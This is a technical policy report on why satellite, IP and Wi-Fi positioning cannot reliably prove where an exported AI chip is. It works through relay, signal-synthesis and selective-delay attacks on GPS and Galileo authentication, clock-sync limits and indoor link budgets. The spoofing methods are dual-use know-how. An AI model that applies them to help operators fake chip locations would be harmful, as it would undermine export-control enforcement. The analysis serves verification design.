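# Why GPS, IP geolocation and Wi-Fi positioning fail as trustworthy evidence of AI chip location

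## What a chip location check has to prove, and against whom

AI chips are the processors data centres use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Location verification tries to establish, after the sale and usually from a distance, which country a chip is in. Governments want this because the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China and some other countries since October 2022. Those rules govern the sale but provide no way to find out where a chip goes afterwards.

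A chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the organisation that runs it. Each of these transactions creates an opportunity for smuggling, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the resellers are numerous small firms all over the world, and Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know that it intends to divert the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Department of Commerce agency that enforces the rules, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, quoted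 in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The rules also change. In December 2025 the US administration announced plans to approve sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China, McGuire reports in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, so whether a place is off limits depends on the chip and the date.

Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China are uncertain by a factor of more than five. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a median of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" (computing capacity in units of one Nvidia H100 chip) by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI combined two calculations. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted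 or went missing, makes a deduction for false or overstated allegations, and scales up the rest to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each handles. Much of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI assumes could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. No court has yet confirmed most of the allegations.

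Trade records narrow this only a little. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though customs figures can disagree for other reasons.

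In July 2026, US lawmakers moved to put three export control measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The Chip Security Act is under negotiation as part of that bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would require exported chips to have a mechanism for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". This version lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism and allows both physical audits and electronic methods. If the department chose an electronic method, it would need to judge whether that method was reliable.

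### The operator and the verifier

Any such check involves two parties, an operator and a verifier. The operator holds the chip and controls the building, power, cabling and network around it, and may be a cloud company, a university or a front for somebody else. The verifier is the distant party that wants evidence of where the chip is. Avellar and Grunewald list three possible verifiers: BIS, the exporting company, and an officially accredited independent auditor, although no accreditation system exists yet.

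O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that location evidence would let an honest owner show cheaply that it still has its chips, and might spare whole countries from wider export bans. But the verifier does not know which owners are honest, so a useful check has to give the right answer for both honest and dishonest owners, with the same equipment.

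Almost everything between the chip and the verifier belongs to the operator. An AI accelerator normally has no radio. It sits on a board inside a server and sends messages over an internal data link to the host computer, whose operating system and drivers pass them to a network card. The messages then travel over the operator's cables to a gateway, the machine that connects the site to the internet. The verifier sees the internet address of the host or the gateway. That address identifies a point in a network, and the chip can be at the far end of a long private cable from that point.

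*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a Texas A&M University proposal for locating chips over mobile networks, describes this situation in a threat model, a list of what a defender must assume the attacker can do. The operator controls the chip's host software, network, power and physical surroundings, and can eavesdrop on any transmission, delay it, drop it, record it or forward it from somewhere else. In the defender's favour, the paper assumes that the chip's package resists tampering and that a licensed carrier or a neutral host, rather than the chip's owner, runs the private 5G cell at each approved site. Software that reports on the chip from the host gives no protection. Nvidia offers an opt-in service of this kind, but the paper notes that the operator installs the reporting program and so can also disable or remove it.

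Adding a radio slightly reduces what the operator controls. A satellite receiver needs a fairly clear view of the sky, which it can't get inside a metal-filled data hall. In practice, an antenna would have to sit outside and feed the server through a cable, and the operator would own both. Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a 5G radio into the chip's own package, which removes the host computer from the path. In their threat model, the operator still controls the radio path between the chip and the base station.

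### Accuracy and trustworthiness

Phone positioning is a misleading guide to checking a chip's location, because a phone's owner wants to know the true position and has reason to notice and complain when the map is wrong. Engineers could therefore concentrate on accuracy, which is whether the reading is right when nobody interferes. The obstacles to accuracy are weak signals, reflections off buildings and out-of-date databases.

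A location reading is trustworthy if it is right even when the operator wants it to be wrong. A phone that is accurate to three metres is poor evidence of location once its owner wants to appear to be somewhere else. Accuracy in ordinary use is weak evidence of trustworthiness because natural errors scatter, and an observer can reduce them by averaging many readings. An operator who supplies a false input chooses the error and can hold it steady for months, so a hundred readings can agree and all be false.

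CSET's researchers distinguish accuracy from security in the framework that Feldgoise described to Tavenner. A location method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and it can be accurate without being secure. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes the same distinction throughout and remains the usual starting point for work on the subject.

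IAPS distinguishes a hostile operator who blocks the check, so that no answer arrives, from one who falsifies the answer. If the check is blocked, the verifier knows that the chip has not answered and can treat that as grounds for an inspection or, if the chip's design allows it, for switching the chip off. A false answer gives no such warning. Faking a location is also easier in some cases than in others. In one of IAPS's examples, a Russian company runs a chip in the Kaliningrad exclave and must make it appear to be in Gdansk, the Polish city where it is supposed to be. In another, a company in China needs its chip to appear to be anywhere outside China.

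### What a signature proves

One part of the chain can be outside the operator's control. A chipmaker can embed a unique secret key in each chip and keep a record of the matching public key. To check a chip, the verifier sends it a new random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier response fails the check. This is a form of remote attestation, in which a device proves to a distant party which device it is and, in many designs, what software it is running.

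A location check has to identify the individual chip. Tee and Happel (2026) explain in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that if the verifier could not tell one chip from another, the operator could move the real chip abroad and leave a decoy behind to answer the challenges.

But a valid signature proves only that someone or something with access to that key produced this message after the challenge was sent, not that the message is true. Suppose Nvidia fitted its chips with satellite receivers, and the operator in Kaliningrad fed the antenna input the signals that a receiver in Gdansk would pick up. The receiver would calculate a position in Gdansk, the chip would sign it, and the signature would pass every test because the position was already false when the chip signed it. An internet address is even weaker evidence, because it is a property of the route the message took and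 no signature from the chip covers it. Rajaraman and colleagues note that Nvidia's existing attestation service verifies the state of a chip's firmware but not its location.

A chip can prove its identity only while its key stays secret, because an attacker who extracts the key can make other chips pose as the original. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this risk as the main security issue for any on-chip scheme. Nvidia's current key protection is not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, according to Tee and Happel, and the operator has physical access by definition.

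### Three families of method

IAPS sorts chip location methods into three families. In one of them, asset-reported methods, the device works out its own position from outside signals and sends the result to the verifier. The main example is satellite positioning, which is typically precise to within 3 to 100 metres.

Topology-based methods infer a device's location from its surroundings in a network. They look up the Wi-Fi access points or mobile phone masts within range, or the internet address the device's traffic comes from, in a database of known locations. IAPS gives a precision of 50 to 500 metres in most urban areas, but that figure is for tracking mobile phones and does not apply to internet addresses.

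Delay-based methods time messages between the chip and landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark. These methods are imprecise by comparison, with a precision of 10 to 1,000 kilometres depending on the algorithm and the landmarks' locations. IAPS still prefers them against determined cheats. One reason to take that preference seriously is that a trusted server can time the reply with its own clock, whereas the other two families rely on a description of the chip's surroundings that has passed through the operator's equipment.

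For export controls, coarse precision is often enough because the rule usually concerns a country, but checks near borders need more. IAPS cites Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, which are about 300 kilometres apart. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is far closer to Singapore, across a strait about a kilometre wide. A method with an error of 100 kilometres could show that a chip registered in Singapore is not in mainland China, some 2,000 kilometres away, but could not rule out Johor Bahru. That matters if the export approval names Singapore and smugglers use Malaysia as a staging post. Gdansk and Kaliningrad, about 100 kilometres apart, are a harder case because Kaliningrad is part of Russia, which is itself a restricted country.

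Even a perfectly precise location check would leave gaps. A remote check reaches only chips that are powered and connected, so it misses chips in transit or storage. Location also doesn't show who benefits from a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is sound, but it concerns what a government should do with the evidence more than whether the evidence is true. Current US rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips abroad over the internet, and Epoch AI leaves such use out of its smuggling estimate.

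### Three classes of adversary

How much security a check needs depends on who might try to defeat it. IAPS borrows three classes of operator from earlier work by Aarne, Fist and Withers. Minimally adversarial operators, such as a US technology company, will spend little on attacks and try hard to avoid getting caught. An accurate but insecure method will probably be enough for them, mainly because the threat of punishment deters them. Covertly adversarial operators will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid getting caught. IAPS's examples are international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to adversarial governments, such as Huawei. Openly adversarial operators, such as a rogue state or its intelligence agencies, will spend very heavily and do not care about getting caught. IAPS calls for provably secure hardware or software against them, because deterrence has failed.

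The smuggling that US prosecutors allege falls mostly in the covert class. Rajaraman and colleagues describe an indictment over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went from a Californian business through Malaysia and Singapore to China, with false paperwork about the end user. Avellar and Grunewald describe another case in which the defendants allegedly set out dummy servers for inspectors to find. Epoch AI estimates that chips could resell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. On $300 million of servers, that would be a gross margin of at least $150 million, from which smugglers could pay to falsify a location.

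## Theory: why a one-way satellite signal cannot prove where a receiver is

Satellite positioning signals travel one way, from satellite to receiver, and the receiver must compute both its position and the time from them. An operator who delays all the signals equally changes the computed time without changing the computed position.

### From arrival times to a position

The United States' GPS and the European Union's Galileo use satellites that carry atomic clocks and orbit more than 20,000 kilometres up. Each satellite broadcasts a radio signal with two layers. The first is the spreading code, a fast pattern of bits that differs for each satellite and is public on ordinary civilian signals. The second is the navigation message, a slow stream of data that carries the time and the satellite's orbit, sent at 50 bits per second on the older civilian GPS signal.

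A receiver generates its own copy of each satellite's code and shifts the copy until it lines up with the incoming signal, which shows when the signal arrived. It reads the transmission time from the message and uses the orbit data to compute where the satellite was at that time. The difference between the two times, multiplied by the speed of light, is the distance to the satellite. If the receiver had a perfect clock, three distances would fix its position.

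No affordable receiver has one. Light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, and clocks stable enough to keep up, such as caesium oscillators, are expensive. The measured distance therefore contains the error of the receiver's own clock, and engineers call it a pseudorange. Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues (2011), in *On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks*, write it like this:

Rᵢ = dᵢ + c·δ

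Here Rᵢ is the pseudorange to satellite i, dᵢ is the true distance, c is the speed of light and δ is how far ahead the receiver's clock is. The true distance depends on the receiver's unknown coordinates x, y and z through dᵢ² = (x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)², where xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ are the satellite's known coordinates. The clock error is a fourth unknown, but it is the same in every equation because one clock timed all the signals. Four satellites therefore give four equations for four unknowns, and with more than four the receiver computes a best fit. The solution includes the exact time, which is why telephone networks and financial exchanges use GPS receivers as clocks.

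Many receivers never measure an absolute travel time. *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, in which the receiver assumes a travel time for the first signal to arrive, between 65 and 85 milliseconds for GPS, and times the others relative to that signal.

### What a delay does to the answer

The operator of the chip in Kaliningrad that is supposed to be in Gdansk could put an antenna on a roof in Gdansk and relay everything it picks up to the chip's receiver. In this example, the relayed signals arrive 50 milliseconds late. The table uses invented but realistic distances and a receiver clock that runs one millisecond fast.

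| Satellite | True distance from the Gdansk roof (km) | Pseudorange without delay (km) | Pseudorange with 50 ms delay (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,500 | 20,800 | 35,790 |
| B | 21,800 | 22,100 | 37,090 |
| C | 23,000 | 23,300 | 38,290 |
| D | 24,600 | 24,900 | 39,890 |

Light travels about 14,990 kilometres in 50 milliseconds, so every pseudorange grows by that amount. The differences between one satellite's pseudorange and the next stay at 1,300, 1,200 and 1,600 kilometres, so the computed position is still the roof in Gdansk. The extra distance is the same in all four equations, so the solution puts it into the one term they share, c·δ. The receiver computes that its clock is 51 milliseconds fast instead of one and overcorrects, leaving the clock 50 milliseconds behind true time. A delay of an hour would give the same position, provided the receiver had no other source of time.

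Capturing real signals and rebroadcasting them elsewhere is usually called meaconing, the term used in *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026), the European Space Agency's account of an annual interference trial. Unlike in most spoofing, every bit the receiver decodes is genuine.

Narula and Humphreys (2017), in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization*, proved that the problem affects every one-way system. In their model, the arrival time a receiver measures is the transmission time plus the travel time, minus the receiver's clock offset, plus noise. A delay added by an attacker changes that sum in the same way as a change in the clock offset, so without some further assumption no processing can tell the two apart, even with cryptography. The proof holds even if the receiver knows its own position, which is what a verifier checking a chip is trying to establish. Detecting the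 delay requires a round-trip measurement, and therefore a message in the other direction.

A satellite receiver therefore reports where an antenna collected its signals. The receiver itself can be anywhere a cable or data link from that antenna reaches.

### One transmitter, several receivers

Tippenhauer and colleagues worked out what an attacker must do to mislead a group of receivers over the air. Their analysis assumes that the attacker's signals reach every receiver and that no genuine signals interfere.

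A single receiver is easy to spoof. The attacker can choose where to place a transmitter, when to send each signal and, on unauthenticated civilian signals, what position to claim for each satellite. The attacker can fix any two of these and calculate the third to produce the false location. One transmitter can also make any number of receivers compute the same false location. The computed position depends only on the differences between arrival times, and signals sent from the same antenna arrive with the same differences everywhere. The receivers' clocks will disagree slightly, because the signals reach more distant receivers later.

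This gives a defender something to check. Two receivers ten metres apart on a ship ought to report positions ten metres apart, but a single transmitter puts both on the same spot. An attacker who wants to preserve the spacing needs several transmitters, each imitating one satellite from a place where its signal reaches every receiver with the right relative delay. The choice of places shrinks as the group grows. For encrypted military signals, where the attacker cannot alter a satellite's claimed position, the results are:

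| Receivers in the group | Where a transmitter imitating one satellite can stand |
|---|---|
| 2 | anywhere on one curved surface (half of a hyperboloid) |
| 3 | on the curve where two such surfaces cross |
| 4 | at no more than two points |
| 5 or more | at one point |

With five or more receivers in a preserved formation, that one point is as far away as the satellite, so the attack is impractical. The attacker has more options with civilian signals, because claiming a different satellite position moves the permitted points. With either kind of signal, two receivers' pseudoranges to a given satellite cannot differ by more than the physical distance between the receivers.

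### When the operator owns the cable

None of these constraints limits an attacker who controls each receiver's input separately, as an operator can for every chip in the building. Tippenhauer and colleagues call spoofing trivial in that case, and the effort grows only in proportion to the number of receivers. Known spacing might not help even against a careless operator. If one roof antenna fed a whole hall of servers through a splitter, unspoofed receivers would also all report the same position, that of the antenna on the roof.

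Most work on satellite spoofing aims to protect a receiver's owner from outsiders. Inside GNSS's *Signal Authentication* treats it as a separate problem when a party submits its own position to someone who grants permissions. Kuhn's *An Asymmetric Security Mechanism for Navigation Signals* (2004) starts from this second problem. One of its examples is an offender on probation who wears an ankle receiver, which a prison computer queries for its location several times an hour.

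Such a person can interfere in two places. The receiver's output is the easier one to defend, because the receiver can sign its reports. The antenna is harder. The wearer can disconnect it, or shut the whole receiver in a shielded box with a small transmitter, and either step gives full control over the input. Kuhn describes three uses of that control:

- In a relaying attack, the receiver gets live signals from a remote antenna at the pretended position, as in the Gdansk example.
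- In a signal-synthesis attack, a generator produces the signals that would arrive at the pretended position. This works when every detail of the signal is public and predictable.
- In a selective-delay attack, the attacker picks up genuine signals at the true position, separates them by satellite and holds each back by a different amount, so that their relative timing matches the pretended position.

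Selective delay needs no antenna abroad, but the attacker cannot send a signal early and so must add a common delay to all of them. By Kuhn's formula, this delay is at most the time light takes to travel between the true and pretended positions, or about a third of a millisecond for 100 kilometres. If the verifier checks unpredictable data from each satellite, at least four satellites must also be in view from both places. Kuhn notes that for GPS this is usually true when the places are within a few thousand kilometres of each other. Motallebighomi and colleagues built a device on this principle and shifted the position that a commercial receiver calculated, without altering the satellite messages.

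### Signing the data

A natural remedy is to have the satellites sign what they broadcast. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) describes the first such service for civilians in regular operation. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) was declared operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has had to carry a tachograph (a device that records driving time) that supports OSNMA.

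A satellite signal has little room for signatures, so Galileo's OSNMA uses short authentication tags and delayed keys. Galileo prepares a long chain of secret keys, in which a one-way calculation turns each key into the one before it, and signs the start of the chain. The satellites broadcast navigation data with a 40-bit tag, computed from the data and a key that is still secret. The key becomes public 30 seconds later for most data and 330 seconds later for a slower set of tags (Fernandez Hernandez, 2025, *Galileo OSNMA*). The receiver then checks that the key belongs to the chain and uses it to recompute the tag. Until the key is released, a forger can only guess the tag, with about a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right.

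Once the key is released, anyone can compute valid tags for false data. The receiver must therefore reject any data and tag that arrive after the release, so it needs a source of time other than the satellites. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (Anderson, Lo and Walter, 2024) explains that a spoofer could otherwise replay genuine signals with a slowly growing delay, until the receiver's clock lags so far that it accepts any data forged with the released key. TESLA is the delayed-key protocol that OSNMA adapts. The paper limits the independent clock's lag to half the key delay, which is 15 seconds for a 30-second delay.

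Authentication protects the orbits, clock corrections and stated time in the message. The receiver gets the pseudorange from the signal's moment of arrival, which no tag covers. Kuhn's 2006 slides, *Positioning Security*, make the general point that ordinary cryptography establishes who is communicating and that nobody has changed the data, but does not authenticate where the parties are or the nanosecond at which the data left. *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (2025) makes the corresponding point that OSNMA authentication depends on whether the data, tag and key are genuine and belong together, within the permitted time. Signals picked up on a roof in Gdansk and relayed to a receiver in Kaliningrad meet that condition. The European GNSS Service Centre says that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing, and presents it as a way to identify unauthenticated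 data.

### Hiding part of the signal

Kuhn's own proposal also protected the timing between satellites. At announced times, every satellite would transmit a hidden marker, a burst of previously unseen code too faint to detect above the background noise. Receivers would record the whole radio band. Some seconds later, the satellites would publish a signed description of the code, and each receiver would search its recording for the markers and measure when each one arrived. An attacker who does not yet know the code cannot generate a marker, and would need at least four large directional antennas to separate the satellites' markers from one another. Verifying a signal requires no secret, so taking a receiver apart reveals nothing that would help an attacker fool other receivers. Encrypted military GPS lacks that property because its receivers share a key. The University of Cambridge's *Secure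 location and positioning systems* cites satellite pay-TV, where providers tried to protect shared keys in tamper-resistant hardware and have fought crackers for two decades.

Versions of this idea are now in orbit. The American one is Chimera (Chips Message Robust Authentication), which replaces small parts of the public spreading code with secret markers. *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package* (Cole and Shah, 2026) describes two ways to release the marker keys. A slow channel sends them through the satellite signal itself, at intervals of minutes, and a fast channel sends a new key over the internet every 1.5 or 6 seconds. The receiver stores the signal, gets the key and checks whether the markers are where they should be.

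Chimera is still an experiment. In March 2025 the US Space Force was considering how to bring the technology into future GPS satellites (Albon, 2025, *Launch delays hamper near-term impact of GPS experimentation program*). The test satellite, NTS-3, was launched that August (Albon, 2025, *Space Force launches satellite to explore new GPS technology*). A year later Cole and Shah still described Chimera as an NTS-3 experiment, with an adaptation proposed for a future GPS service.

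Galileo is closer to a working service. Its Signal Authentication Service encrypts the spreading code of one signal, called E6-C. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*, a receiver can use this signal without holding secret keys. The centre publishes stretches of the code online, encrypted a second time with OSNMA keys that the satellites have not yet released. Once the satellites release the keys, the receiver can decrypt the code and measure its range to them. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports that five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours on 16 September 2026, and that receivers in Norway and the Netherlands computed their positions from it. Validation should follow in 2027. In a separate experiment, the satellite Pulsar-0 broadcast a signal with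 a watermark that a receiver used to authenticate a pseudorange. *World's First Authenticated Satellite Pseudorange from Orbit* (2025) reports that the check worked against injected spoofing signals.

*On the Limits of Cross-Authentication Checks for GNSS Signals* (2023) notes that an attacker can defeat message authentication alone by estimating the signature bits as they arrive and building a false signal around them in real time. Authenticating the spreading code, as these schemes do, makes such forgeries and selective delay much harder. It does not stop an operator who forwards the entire radio band from another place, because the hidden markers are forwarded too. Kuhn concedes this about the original proposal in his conclusion, and the reasoning also applies to Chimera and to Galileo's new service.

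The signal band is also narrow enough to relay. Kuhn suggests a high-bandwidth signal as one way to make relaying harder, but also calculates that a one-second recording of a 20-megahertz band fits in 25 megabytes. Streaming that continuously takes about 200 megabits per second, which would have been a serious obstacle for a lorry in 2004 but is a small load for an AI data centre.

### Seconds against milliseconds

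Relayed signals arrive late, so the clock checks in these schemes could in principle expose a relay, but they are far too loose. According to Motallebighomi and colleagues, OSNMA requires a receiver's clock to be accurate to within a limit of between 18 seconds and 5 minutes. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, which gives the following comparison.

| Interval | Length |
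|---|---|
| Fibre from Gdansk to Kaliningrad, about 100 km | 0.5 milliseconds |
| Fibre from Singapore to Hong Kong, about 2,580 km | 13 milliseconds |
| Fibre to the far side of the Earth, about 20,000 km | 100 milliseconds |
| Shortest key period on Chimera's fast channel | 1.5 seconds |
| Strictest OSNMA clock requirement | 18 seconds |
| Loosest OSNMA clock requirement | 5 minutes |

Real cables take detours and equipment adds some delay, but the strictest OSNMA requirement is still about 1,400 times the Singapore to Hong Kong figure. No place on Earth is far enough away for a relay to miss the deadline. The deadline exists to stop people from forging data with a published key, and a coarse clock is enough for that, so this is not a design fault in OSNMA.

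### A trusted clock inside the chip

The best reply to the replay argument is that the chip could have an independent source of true time. δ would then no longer be an unknown that could absorb a 13-millisecond delay, and a relayed signal would make the satellites' time disagree with the chip's. Kuhn names a highly stable oscillator in the receiver and authenticated two-way ranging as the only two defences against relaying.

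Kuhn puts the error of a simple crystal oscillator at less than one part in 100,000. At that rate, the clock could drift by 13 milliseconds in about 21 minutes, and by the half-millisecond delay between Gdansk and Kaliningrad in 50 seconds. To stay within 13 milliseconds for a week, it would need an error of about two parts in 100 million, nearly 500 times smaller. Better oscillators can achieve this, but they cost more. A straight-line radio relay would reduce the allowable error by a third, because radio signals travel faster through air than light does through glass fibre.

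The receiver's clock also has to be set, which again involves the operator's network. Anderson and colleagues analyse the standard exchange, in which the receiver sends a signed message to a time server and gets a signed reply with the server's timestamps. The signatures protect the timestamps but don't prevent the messages from being delayed. An extra delay in one direction shifts the usual estimate of the clock error by half that delay. *Encryption is Futile* (2018) presents this as a basic limit on setting clocks over any untrusted network, whatever the protocol. The receiver can still calculate firm upper and lower bounds on its clock error, but the gap between them is as large as the round-trip time, and added delay only widens it.

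This result means that a satellite signal adds very little to a location check if the chip sets its clock at the time of the check. Suppose a chip is reported to be in Singapore but is really in Hong Kong, and it sets its clock from a trusted server in Singapore. The round trip through 2,580 kilometres of fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds, so the clock can be set only to within 13 milliseconds either way. That is just enough to hide the delay from relaying the satellite signal from Singapore to Hong Kong. A much shorter round trip would set the clock precisely enough to expose the delay, but it would also show that the chip was near the server, without any satellite signal.

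The trusted clock is useful only if somebody sets it before the operator takes possession, for example at the factory, and it then keeps time without outside correction. It would need its own battery, because Anderson and colleagues require a clock that never stops between settings, and servers spend weeks in transit or storage. To stay within 13 milliseconds over a year, the clock's rate could be off by at most about four parts in ten billion. The clock would also have to resist tampering by the operator. The proofs by Anderson and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the clock, but a chip's operator controls the chip's temperature and power supply, both of which can affect an oscillator. Meeting these requirements is possible, but it would add a new tamper-resistant component to every chip, on top of the satellite receiver.

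### Checks on the signal itself

Physical-layer checks examine the radio wave instead of the data it carries. Tippenhauer and colleagues list several from earlier work, including signal strength, polarisation, the direction from which each signal arrives, and comparison with motion sensors. Genuine satellites are spread across the sky, while a spoofer's signals often come from one spot, so direction is a good test against a nearby attacker. Motallebighomi and colleagues exclude such checks from their attack model, so their result does not show that these checks are useless.

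Checking the direction a satellite signal comes from requires at least two antennas a known distance apart. The check works only if the operator cannot replace the antennas with cables, because a signal in a cable carries no direction of its own and the operator could feed each input whatever the check expects. The antennas and receiver would therefore have to form one sealed unit, protected against someone enclosing it in a shielded box and transmitting to it from several sides. The unit would also have to sit on the roof, away from the chip in its rack.

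That separation recreates the original problem. A sealed unit on a roof in Gdansk could prove that it was in Gdansk and sign the result with its own key, while the chip it was supposed to locate ran in Kaliningrad, connected by a data link. To rule this out, the unit would have to time a signed exchange with the chip and show that the reply came back too quickly to have come from across the border.

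## Measurements and experiments on satellite positioning

The antenna has to sit on the roof because satellite signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground. Motallebighomi and colleagues give a typical power of −127.5 dBm, or about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts. The unit dBm measures power in decibels (dB) relative to a thousandth of a watt, and every 10 dB is a factor of ten. *COIN-GPS*, by Nirjon, Liu and colleagues, puts the background radio noise at about −111 dBm, some 45 times the power of the signal.

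A receiver can find the signal anyway by comparing the incoming radio with its own copy of the spreading code. Over thousands of code bits, the matching signal adds up while the noise largely cancels. Comparing a longer stretch reveals weaker signals, but only up to a point, because the bits of the navigation message keep reversing the sign of the code. Unless the receiver already knows those bits, parts of the signal then cancel each other. An amplifier doesn't help when a signal is too faint, because it amplifies the noise as well.

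### Reception indoors

Building materials then block most of the remaining signal. Schwieger (2008), in *High-Sensitivity GPS*, quotes the following losses at a frequency close to that of civilian GPS.

| Material | Loss (dB) |
|---|---|
| Dry wall | 1 |
| Glass | 1 to 4 |
| Shaded glass | 10 |
| Steel fabric mats | 2 to 11 |
| Brick | 5 to 31 |
| Concrete | 12 to 43 |
| Reinforced concrete | 29 to 33 |

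Nirjon and colleagues simulated satellite signals passing through several materials and found a loss of more than 200 dB in steel, compared with 5 to 15 dB for each foot of concrete or wood. Under a continuous metal roof, a receiver would depend on whatever signal leaked in through skylights, doors and gaps.

Schwieger also tested three high-sensitivity receivers, bought in 2006, in a concrete building. At points near windows and further inside, the three receivers produced a position 72, 42 and 18 per cent of the time. Typical errors were 40 to 50 metres beside a window. In the middle of a room, one receiver got no position and the other two had errors of 60 to 90 metres. In a windowless room and in the cellar, none picked up any signal.

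Nirjon and colleagues tested satellite positioning at 31 spots in five single-storey premises near Seattle, including a DIY store and a warehouse supermarket. Ordinary receivers never got a fix. The team then used a directional antenna that they could point at different parts of the roof, and did the heavy computation on remote servers. This setup got a fix at 20 of the 31 spots, with a median error just under 10 metres.

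Other measurements show GPS performing better indoors. In *Indoor Positioning Using GPS Revisited*, Kjærgaard, Blunck and colleagues found that good receivers worked in many buildings with ordinary walls and roofs. Errors were below 5 metres in wooden buildings and below 10 metres in most of the brick and concrete ones. The common claim that GPS does not work indoors is therefore too strong. Whether it works depends on the roof, the walls, the receiver and the distance to the nearest window.

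The evidence from data halls comes from engineers' experience, because none of these three studies took measurements in one. In 2019 a member of the North American Network Operators' Group asked its mailing list whether a GPS clock would work inside a data centre. Snijders (2019), in *NTP question*, replied that it would not if the antenna was indoors, and advised renting a spot on the roof and running a cable to the rack. Ott (2019) gave the same advice and added that server processors and memory emit radio noise between 1.2 and 2 GHz, a range that includes the GPS frequencies. This noise can drown out GPS indoors even where the building lets some signal through.

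### A worked link budget

A link budget starts with the power of a signal and subtracts each loss on the way to the receiver. The example below is for a chip in a single-storey hall with a reinforced concrete roof. The roof loss is the middle of the range Schwieger quotes. The 10 dB loss for the rack and the server's metal case is an assumption.

| Step | Change (dB) | Signal power (dBm) |
|---|---|---|
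| Open sky | | −127.5 |
| After the concrete roof | −31 | −158.5 |
| After the rack and server case | −10 | −168.5 |
| Weakest signal that Schwieger's best receiver could track | | −159 |

The chip's receiver falls short by 9.5 dB, so it gets about a ninth of the power it needs. The assumed rack loss hardly affects the outcome, because the roof alone leaves only half a decibel to spare. Newer receivers can do slightly better, but one that Schwieger mentions, with a limit of −160 dBm, would still be 8.5 dB short.

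With a thin concrete roof that weakens the signal by only 12 dB, the same calculation gives −149.5 dBm, which leaves the receiver a margin of 9.5 dB. Even that margin is optimistic, because the limits apply to tracking a signal the receiver has already found, and finding one requires a stronger signal. The budget also leaves out the radio noise that Ott describes.

A satellite receiver inside a server might work in one permitted data centre and fail in another. A verifier can treat a missing location as a warning only if honest operators can normally provide one, and an operator in a concrete building would have a good excuse for not doing so.

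### How data centres get satellite time

Data centres already use satellite signals, mainly to set their clocks, and receive them through antennas on the roof. Under the standard arrangement at Equinix, which rents out space in its data centres, the customer reserves part of the roof for an antenna and installs a custom cable from there to the data hall (Jantzen, 2022, *I need to install a GPS antenna for timing services*).

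Copper cable weakens the signal too. The cable maker HUBER+SUHNER's *Revolutionising GNSS connectivity for hyperscale data centers* gives a loss of 0.2 to 0.3 dB per metre, so the signal loses 20 to 30 dB over 100 metres, about as much as it would passing through a concrete wall. Amplifiers near the antenna can make up for this, because they boost the signal before the cable weakens it.

Optical fibre avoids most of the problem. Meta (2022) tested a system at its Dublin office that converts the antenna's radio signal to laser light, sends it through fibre and converts it back. The signal can travel several kilometres without an amplifier. The fibre adds about 4.9 nanoseconds of delay per metre, but Meta found the total delay from the antenna constant enough for its equipment to subtract.

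This is ordinary equipment, sold for legitimate uses, that already lets a receiver work kilometres from its antenna. An antenna in Singapore could feed a receiver across the strait in Johor Bahru over a link like the one Meta tested, and the receiver would report its location as Singapore.

Meta puts satellite receivers in a few clock units rather than in every server. These units pass the time on over the data centre's network, and Meta designed each one to serve up to a million machines. A chipmaker that wanted a satellite position for every chip would have to ask operators to install and maintain a radio feed to each server.

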